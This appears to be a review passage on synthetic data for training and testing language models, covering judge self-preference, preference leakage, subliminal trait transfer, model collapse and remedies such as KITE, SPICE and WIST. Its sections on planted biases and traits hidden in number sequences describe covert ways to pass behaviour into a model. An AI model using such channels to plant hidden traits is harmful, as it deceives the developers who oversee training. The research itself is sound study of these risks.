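Silencer, the remedy, has several models write tests for the same task:

1. Each model draws on all the models' lists of topics when it writes its questions.
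2. A randomly chosen model rewords each question.
3. Each model reviews its reference answers after seeing the other models' answers and reasoning.
4. A program combines the tests. It gives more weight to a test whose results agree with those of the combined test, and repeats the calculation until the weights settle.

Yuan and colleagues applied these steps to BenchMaker, an existing method for generating tests. The last column shows how closely models' scores on the generated mathematics test correlated with their scores on the human one:

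| Version | Self-bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| With the tests also combined in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| With the weights from step 4 | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Most of the improvement came from combining the tests, and dilution can explain much of it. If three models contribute equally, only a third of the questions are a given model's own, so a bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033. The researchers measured 0.031 with three models. Reviewing the reference answers raised the share of correct ones only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

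Generating tests with Silencer uses about 30% more tokens than generating them without it. Silencer also needs several models that can write good questions, which a developer with a single strong teacher may not have.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Researchers usually call marking bias self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge responses by criteria that a program could also check, such as whether a response contained commas or whether code passed a test. Most of the models were more likely to pass their own faulty code than that of unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but 97% of its verdicts on code were correct, so it must have passed very little of the other models' faulty code. The bias matters more in a medical test with subjective criteria, where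 it shifted scores by up to 10 points. On the objective criteria for following instructions, a majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Some of what looks like self-preference may be uncertainty. A judge that cannot solve a question may not recognise the better of two responses, and may pick its own wrong one by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's inferior response with an equally inferior one from another model. If, for example, the judge picks its own inferior response 40% of the time and the other model's 36% of the time, only 4 percentage points can be due to self-preference. They repeated the experiments of four earlier papers and found that uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

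That result weakens the case that models favour themselves, but it doesn't show that a teacher marks reliably. A teacher that marks its own mistakes as correct because it can't solve the question will probably also accept those mistakes from a student.

Hiding who wrote an answer does little to reduce this bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and showing or hiding the models' names changed the effect by only about 8%. Labels did matter in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), where models made selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. With labels, they gave higher scores to selections marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, even if the labels were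 false. Perhaps written answers have a style that judges respond to without a label, and selections do not.

Retraining a judge can reduce its preference for its own writing. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B compare summaries of news articles and scored its preference for its own, with 0 meaning no preference. The score was 0.258 before retraining. It was 0.193 after training on the model's own responses to a set of general questions, 0.159 after training on responses from four models, and −0.013 after training on responses written by people. The 70-billion-parameter version also improved most with human data, from 0.238 to 0.060.

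### A strong examiner and weaker students

All these biases favour the examiner, which matters less if the examiner is not one of the models being compared. Xu and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude each test three weaker open models on Bemba. All three examiners put Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third, with similar average ranks. They disagreed most over Qwen3, which had an average rank of 2.56 from GPT, 2.34 from Gemini and 2.29 from Claude. The researchers conclude that strong models remain reliable for testing weaker ones when the gap in quality is large.

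A teacher and its student are usually in this position, so self-bias is not a reason to reject teacher-written tests in general. But the evidence is limited to agreement among the three examiners, so it would not reveal a bias they share.

Gap scores are an exception, because the teacher's own response is half of the comparison and a teacher that also judges may overrate it.

### Students that write like the judge

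The examiner is also less independent if the student has trained on its output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B respond to the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each teacher's responses. The three teachers then judged the students against each other.

The leakage score measures how much better each student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges, but only 40% of the time when Gemini does. Its average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher, which gives 20%. The leakage score is the mean of this figure for the two students. Averaged over two tests of open-ended questions, the scores were:

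| Teachers, who are also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score depends on disagreement between the judges, so it will be near zero if GPT-4o and Llama both rate the same kind of response highly. The last row therefore does not show that they judge each other's students fairly.

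When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own student's responses, the judges did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students' responses apart 82% of the time, so the responses carried traces of the teacher. With a newer Gemini model as judge, rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

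Using a judge less closely related to the teacher also reduced the leakage. With the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were from different series by the same companies. The score was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of responses for the students to learn from, instead of writing them. Mixing in other data reduced the leakage in proportion to that data's share, but there was no threshold at which the leakage disappeared. The leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

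This objection applies to some of the results described earlier. GPT-4 gave Lion a score close to that of its teacher, ChatGPT, which belongs to the same model family as GPT-4. AutoDetect's students also trained on GPT-4's answers, but their gains on mathematics and programming tests do not depend on a judge's preferences.

In a closed loop, leakage could also hide the student's remaining weaknesses. As the student picks up the teacher's style, a teacher that also judges may give it higher marks. The gap then narrows, and instructions the student still can't follow drop off the list of hard ones.

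Li and colleagues measured how much more often the judge's errors favoured the related student. Changing the judge's instructions did not reduce this figure, which went from 17.8 to 18.3, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples lowered the figure to 7.3.

### Blind spots and social skew

A fairer judge cannot make up for questions that the teacher never writes. AttrPrompt, which Yu, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to broaden generated data. The teacher lists attributes of a task, such as the topic, with several values for each, and then writes examples for random combinations of those values. But the teacher still writes the lists, so if they contain no place in East Africa, no combination will include one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, mathematics tests written with AttrPrompt had a self-bias of 0.143, compared with 0.121 for BenchMaker.

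Xu and colleagues measured this skew in Bemba and Aymara, where all three models they studied used a less varied vocabulary than people do, even though the prompts specified a wide range of topics and styles. A student trained on these texts would learn a narrower Bemba than its speakers use. The teacher's tests would be unlikely to reveal this, because the questions would be written in the same narrow Bemba.

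Students can also inherit social biases from text that looks neutral. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) demonstrated this by planting biases, and found the effect clearest in open-ended writing. Because the biases were planted, the result shows that transfer is possible, but not how much bias an ordinary teacher passes on. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), students trained on synthetic data did worse than a baseline on tests of toxic language, gender bias and truthfulness. The traits they acquired depended on both the model that generated the data and the prompts it received.

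### Traits hidden in strings of numbers

A student can even acquire a trait from data that have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed much the same procedure. They instructed a teacher to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A program discarded any response that contained anything except numbers and separators. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trained on 10,000 of the remaining responses. When the researchers asked the student to name its favourite animal, it sometimes gave the teacher's.

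The effect was fragile. With the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as in training, the model in one experiment named wolves 8.9% of the time before training and 50.4% afterwards. Without a system prompt, the figure was only 12.9%. The effect also depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters.

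Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find subliminal learning with full training, in a model with 160 million parameters. They also found it between different models, though usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, the student's preference exceeded every control student's in 97% of runs, with a median increase of 35 percentage points in those runs. Between two model families, this happened in 14% of runs, with a median increase of 2.5 points. In the Pythia models, much of the signal was in how often each number occurred. Numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies produced 40% to 92% of the effect.

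A student is therefore probably at less risk when it learns from the text of an unrelated commercial teacher than when it learns from a copy of itself, as in some self-play methods. White-box distillation may carry more risk. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's token probabilities, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

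Animal preferences are harmless, but other traits may also pass on in this way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that behaviour a teacher had learned from a benchmark passed to students through number sequences. Checking the training data for copies of the test questions would not detect this transfer.

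Such traits can leave signs in the training data that another method can find. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, kept the model fixed and searched for the system prompt that made the training data most probable. They first optimised the prompt as a list of numbers, then had the model put it into words and kept the wordings that fitted the data best. In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting prompt named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also worked on some datasets that had not changed the student's preference. However, the teacher's preference in these number experiments came from a system prompt, which is what the method searches for.

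## Loss of variety in generated data

The model-written Bemba texts in the last section had a narrower vocabulary than texts written by people, and generated data in other languages often have the same fault. A student model can train on thousands of sound, difficult questions that cover only a few kinds of problem.

### How the data become narrow

A language model tends to repeat its most probable patterns. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a love story about a nurse. By default the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. Some stories mentioned the nurse "and his partner" at the start but still made the nurse a woman later. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, had open models write sentences for four language tasks. So many sentences were near-duplicates that the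 researchers often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data as they needed. Changing the prompt does not reliably prevent these patterns. Including easy, hard and ambiguous examples in the prompt, or asking for ambiguous ones, had no consistent effect on how easily another model learned from the results.

Searching for the weaker model's failures can narrow the data further, because the search returns to whatever has worked before, as the search methods PAIR and OPRO did. ProbeLLM's broad search is meant to counter this.

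Repeated training on generated data also gradually removes rare cases. This happens even if the model is not biased toward particular patterns and nobody is searching for failures, because a rare topic can be missing from a sample by chance.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measures compare words. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this sequence has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, then:

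ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

*Self-Instruct* accepted a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score with every existing instruction was below 0.7. The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common.

Word overlap can be misleading, as three short questions show:

- A: "What is 9 °C in Fahrenheit?" (48.2 °F)
- B: "What is a fall of 9 °C in Fahrenheit?" (16.2 °F)
- C: "A room cools by 9 °C. How many Fahrenheit degrees does it lose?" (16.2 °F)

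B and C are the same problem in different words, while A tests another skill. Yet A and B have the higher ROUGE-L. They share six words in order and have 15 words in total, so their score is 12/15, or 0.80. B and C share only "a", "9", "°C" and "Fahrenheit", so their score is 8/22, or 0.36. The filter therefore rejects B if A is already in the pool, even though B would expose the student's weakness, and accepts C as new if B is in the pool.

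Lago and colleagues instead used Jaccard similarity with a limit of 0.4. This measure is the number of items two texts share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Applied to single words, it gives 0.67 for A and B and 0.22 for B and C, so the decisions would be the same.

Embeddings can be used to detect that two texts with different words have similar meanings. The usual distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and the average distance over many pairs measures the variety of a collection. Embedding distance would probably help with B and C, but A is also about converting temperatures and might be as close to B and C as they are to each other.

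A third approach is to list the skills that each question requires and count how many skills the collection covers. The three questions cover two skills, converting readings and converting differences. If the list contained only "unit conversion", they would cover one. The count misses any skill that isn't on the list.

How varied the same data appears can depend heavily on the measure. Schaffelder and Gatt compared responses by people and by language models to the same questions. On a word-based scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more varied, people scored 89.2 and the models 79.6. The gap in average embedding distance was much smaller, with 0.971 for people and 0.951 for the models. The models' responses were about three times as long, which may explain part of the gap in wording, because longer texts are more likely to share phrases.

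### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes model collapse mainly to sampling. Suppose one training question in 1,000 is about temperature differences, and a model learns this proportion exactly and writes 1,000 new questions. The probability that none is about temperature differences is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case, a model trained only on the new questions would never encounter the topic, and neither would its successors.

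If the topic survives, its share may have grown or shrunk, and it can still disappear in the next round. After five rounds, the probability that it has disappeared is about 73%. A topic that makes up a tenth of the questions is very unlikely to disappear. Real models also make errors in learning the proportions, which can further reduce variety.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a small Meta model with 125 million parameters. They first trained it on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28, meaning that the model predicted the text less well. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the model became only slightly worse. That version had ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

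In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on children's stories and had each model write a new collection of stories to train the next. The models got worse with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones. The larger amount of data was not the only reason, because models trained on equally large collections of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

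A simple linear model shows why keeping the data helps. If the error after the first round is 1, the error after *n* rounds is:

- with replacement: *n*
- with growing collections of purely generated data: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*
- with all data kept: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

After ten rounds, these are 10, 2.9 and 1.5. The first two keep growing without limit, but the third never exceeds 1.65.

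Limiting the error does not preserve all the variety. In a separate experiment with pictures of faces, a model trained on the accumulated data still seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. Later theory gives less reason for optimism. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that even a small share of low-quality generated data can stop a linear model's error from falling as the collection grows. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that small fixed proportions of human data are not enough, and that more is needed than earlier work implied.

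Most teachers in this field are not part of such a loop. GPT-4, for example, does not change when a student trains on its questions, so the student can inherit GPT-4's narrow range, but that range doesn't get narrower with each round. The risk is greater when a model trains repeatedly on its own questions, as in R-Zero, or when developers train new teachers on the output of old ones.

### Strong skills and weak skills

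An average score can hide a loss of variety if some skills improve while others decline. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines this in models that write their own training questions. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, checks the answers and corrects any errors.

The student's mastery of each skill was estimated separately with DINA, a statistical model from educational testing. A language model first lists the skills that each question requires. DINA then assumes that a student who has mastered all of them has a 90% chance of answering correctly, and that a student who lacks at least one has a 10% chance. A program uses the student's right and wrong answers to calculate the probability that the student has mastered each skill.

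Suppose five questions require only the conversion of temperature differences, and the program starts with a 50% probability that the student has mastered this skill. Each correct answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 9, and each wrong answer divides them by 9. With three correct answers out of five, the odds are 9 to 1, so the probability of mastery is 90%. With two correct answers, it is 10%. When questions require several skills, the student's other answers help to show which skill the student lacks.

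Luo and colleagues applied this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the school word problems in GSM8K. After the model trained on accumulated synthetic data, its estimated mastery rose in some skills that were already strong, such as handling data and money, and fell in some weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. They found the same tendency on other tests. In their main experiment, training on questions written from a few examples lowered the model's overall GSM8K score only slightly, from 78.3% to 78.0%.

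The diagnosis can make small changes look large. In the five-question example, one more mistake lowers the estimated mastery from 90% to 10%. No experts checked the skill lists, and Luo and colleagues describe the scores as a heuristic, not a calibrated measurement. The direction of the changes is therefore more credible than their size.

### KITE's questions for weak skills

To counter this pattern, Luo and colleagues developed KITE. In each round, the student writes 2,000 questions aimed at its weak skills, the program selects 500, and GPT-5-mini supplies checked answers. Training then restarts from the original model on all the data so far, including the initial human-written examples.

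Simply asking for questions about a weak skill often produces easy or formulaic ones. A common remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely. Rios-Sialer cites evidence that this adds more incoherence than novelty. KITE instead changes the probabilities according to their order. If a token has probability *q* and is the *r*th most probable, its new probability is proportional to:

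*q* × *r*^0.75

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The multipliers are 1, 1.68 and 2.28, and after rescaling the probabilities are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The first token is still the most probable, but by a smaller margin. In a real vocabulary, this method multiplies the probability of the 10,000th most probable token by 1,000 before rescaling, so it can also produce nonsense.

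The selection step is meant to remove questions that are too easy or too far beyond the student. The student answers each question ten times, and a program converts the answers into embeddings. Kernel boundary uncertainty, or KBU, measures how many substantially different answers there are, giving less weight to answers that the student itself considers improbable. The program builds a matrix *A* from the weighted similarities between the answers, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and calculates:

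KBU = −log tr(*A*²)

Here tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. If the answers fall into groups, with identical answers within each group and completely different answers across groups, tr(*A*²) is the sum of the squares of each group's share. In the temperature example, the student answered eight times, giving one answer five times, another twice and a third once. With equal weights, the sum is 0.39 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.47 and KBU is 0.76, which corresponds to about two different answers. If all eight answers had been the same, KBU would have been zero.

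KITE selects questions from the middle 60% of KBU scores. This would probably exclude a question that the student always gets wrong in the same way, even though GPT-5-mini could have supplied the correct answer. Luo and colleagues argue that such questions offer little to learn from. The program also scales distances by the median distance between answers to the same question, so ten paraphrases of one answer can get the same score as ten different answers.

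### A gain of one point

Luo and colleagues compared KITE with other sources of data on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU), MATH and GPQA. All the methods that generated data used the same human-written examples, added the same number of new questions and had GPT-5-mini check the answers. These are average scores after five rounds, in percent:

| Training data | Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
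|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.10 | 46.32 | 43.45 |
| Human data only | 71.92 | 47.48 | 44.55 |
| With *Self-Instruct* | 71.45 | 46.70 | 43.90 |
| With CDS, which targets weak skills but does not use KBU | 71.79 | 47.63 | 44.57 |
| With ToEdit, which edits individual tokens | 71.98 | 47.75 | 44.57 |
| With KITE | 72.86 | 48.44 | 45.23 |

Adding 2,500 ordinary generated questions to the human data lowered the scores of all three students. This may be the more useful result for a developer, because the questions were not worth adding even though their answers had been checked.

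KITE raised Qwen's average by 1.76 points, but human data alone raised it by 0.82. The remaining gain of 0.94 is small, with five more correct answers out of 500 on MATH and one more out of 198 on GPQA. Luo and colleagues consider the improvement on GSM8K the most reliable and do not claim a significant one on GPQA. But KITE had the highest average for all five students they tested, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation. The human-data version also trained on fewer examples, so the comparison does not show that KITE's questions are better than the same number of new ones written by people.

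Targeting weak skills seems to account for much of the benefit. Without it, Llama-3-8B's average fell from 45.2% to 43.2%, slightly below its score before training. Removing the change to the token probabilities lowered the average by only 0.3 points. Replacing KBU with a measure of uncertainty about individual tokens lowered it by 1.3 points, so KBU appears to be useful despite its faults. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the skill diagnosis after training with KITE, so it is unclear whether the weak skills improved.

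In a longer run, Llama-3.2-3B kept improving for nine rounds, by a smaller amount each time. The change to the token probabilities may matter more in ordinary text. When Llama-3-8B trained repeatedly on its own Wikipedia-style text, generated at a high temperature, its perplexity on real text rose in every round. With KITE, perplexity remained stable, even without the skill diagnosis.

### Data from several models

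Using several teachers could reduce the influence of any one model's habits. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this with the Llama 3.1 models from their study of judges. Those models had been trained on responses from a single Llama model, four models of different families, or people.

They measured how predictable the trained students' responses were to the original, untrained Llama. These are the average perplexities, using source models of about the same size as the student:

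| Source of the responses | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One Llama model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on one Llama model's responses made the students more predictable, while training on four models' responses made them less predictable. But the four models' responses raised perplexity only about 5% or 6% as much as human data did. They also made the students better at predicting human text than before. Variety of meaning changed little.

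The single source in these comparisons was the same model as the student, so some of the benefit attributed to using four sources may come from using models other than the student. A comparison with one unrelated teacher would have separated these two effects. The study also varied only the responses, so it doesn't show whether several teachers would write a wider range of questions.

### Questions based on documents

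A developer can give a model a document so that it writes about something it would not have thought of. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used 20,000 documents. One model writes a question and its answer with a document in the prompt, then tries to answer the question without the document. As in other self-play methods, the model earns the highest reward for writing a question when half of its attempts to answer it succeed.

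One document gives the sizes of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the model used it to write a question about the Moon's diameter. Later, it wrote a question about the distance to the star of an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses. The planet's moon is 3,475 km wide and 374,000 km away, and its star is as large as the Sun, 1,391,000 km across. The star has to be about 400 times as far away as the moon to appear the same size, which puts it roughly 150 million km away. The later question requires more reasoning, but a student could also guess the answer by recognising the Earth's distance from the Sun.

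SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8% to 44.9%. R-Zero, which uses no documents, reached 39.5%. Training on questions from a fixed model with 32 billion parameters gave 43.0%, so a stronger question writer was not enough to match SPICE. In a separate comparison, removing the documents lowered SPICE's score from 43.9% to 40.7%. These test scores measure the variety of the questions only indirectly.

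The choice of documents also affected what the student learned:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.4% | 29.8% |
| General | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Both | 50.6% | 35.0% |

The mixture gave the best overall average but not the best result in either area. A developer who wants a broadly capable student model may have to accept slower progress in each area, at least with the same amount of training.

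### A search that tries new topics

SPICE draws its documents at random from a fixed collection. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model search the web. The developer supplies a subject such as mathematics, and the model divides it into a tree of narrower and narrower topics. A program checks the broader topics against Wikipedia titles to remove invented ones. The narrowest topics become search terms, and the model writes questions from the pages it finds.

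A two-level tree, in which the model lists specific topics directly, produced about 40 topics. Deeper trees produced many more. This suggests that a model asked for a list of topics soon runs out, even in a subject as large as mathematics, and that it produces more when asked for subdivisions first.

WIST chooses topics by balancing past success against the chance of finding something new. A question counts as useful if the student solves it in three to five of eight attempts. For each topic, the program uses the last five results to draw a random score between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution. Topics with more useful questions tend to score higher, and the program picks the topic with the highest score next.

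If four of a topic's last five questions were useful, its score averages 0.71. An untried topic's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5 but is still the higher of the two 29% of the time. The search therefore spends more time on a weakness that yields useful questions, but still tries other topics. Once the student masters a topic, its questions stop being useful and its score falls. After 50 training steps, this method gave better results in mathematics than choosing topics at random.

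With Qwen3-4B-Base, WIST averaged 43.1%, compared with 41.8% for SPICE and 40.6% for R-Zero. But Li and colleagues gave SPICE only mathematics documents. In SPICE's own experiments, leaving out general documents had lowered the score by 1.7 points, which could explain WIST's whole lead over SPICE. WIST did slightly worse than SPICE with one of the two smallest students, perhaps because web pages contain more irrelevant or misleading text than a selected collection.

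### Comparing the remedies

An overlap filter takes little computation, but it can only remove text. If a model keeps writing about the same few topics, the developer has to generate more text to replace what was removed, and the result may still cover only those topics. Using several teachers makes the wording more varied, but there is less evidence that it makes the content more varied. It can also have side effects. When Schaffelder and Gatt mixed responses from larger models, the 70-billion-parameter student gave more harmful answers to prompts designed to get around its safety training.

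According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the standard protection against model collapse is to keep human-written data in the mix. This preserves rare cases already in the data but can't add missing ones. Lion mixed easy questions with hard ones. The easy questions help a student model retain what it knows but do little for missing topics.

Documents are the most promising source of new content, and a search like WIST's can keep a question writer from focusing on one weakness. But their variety depends on who wrote them. As language models write more of the web, a search for new material may increasingly return the same narrow text that the developer wanted to avoid.
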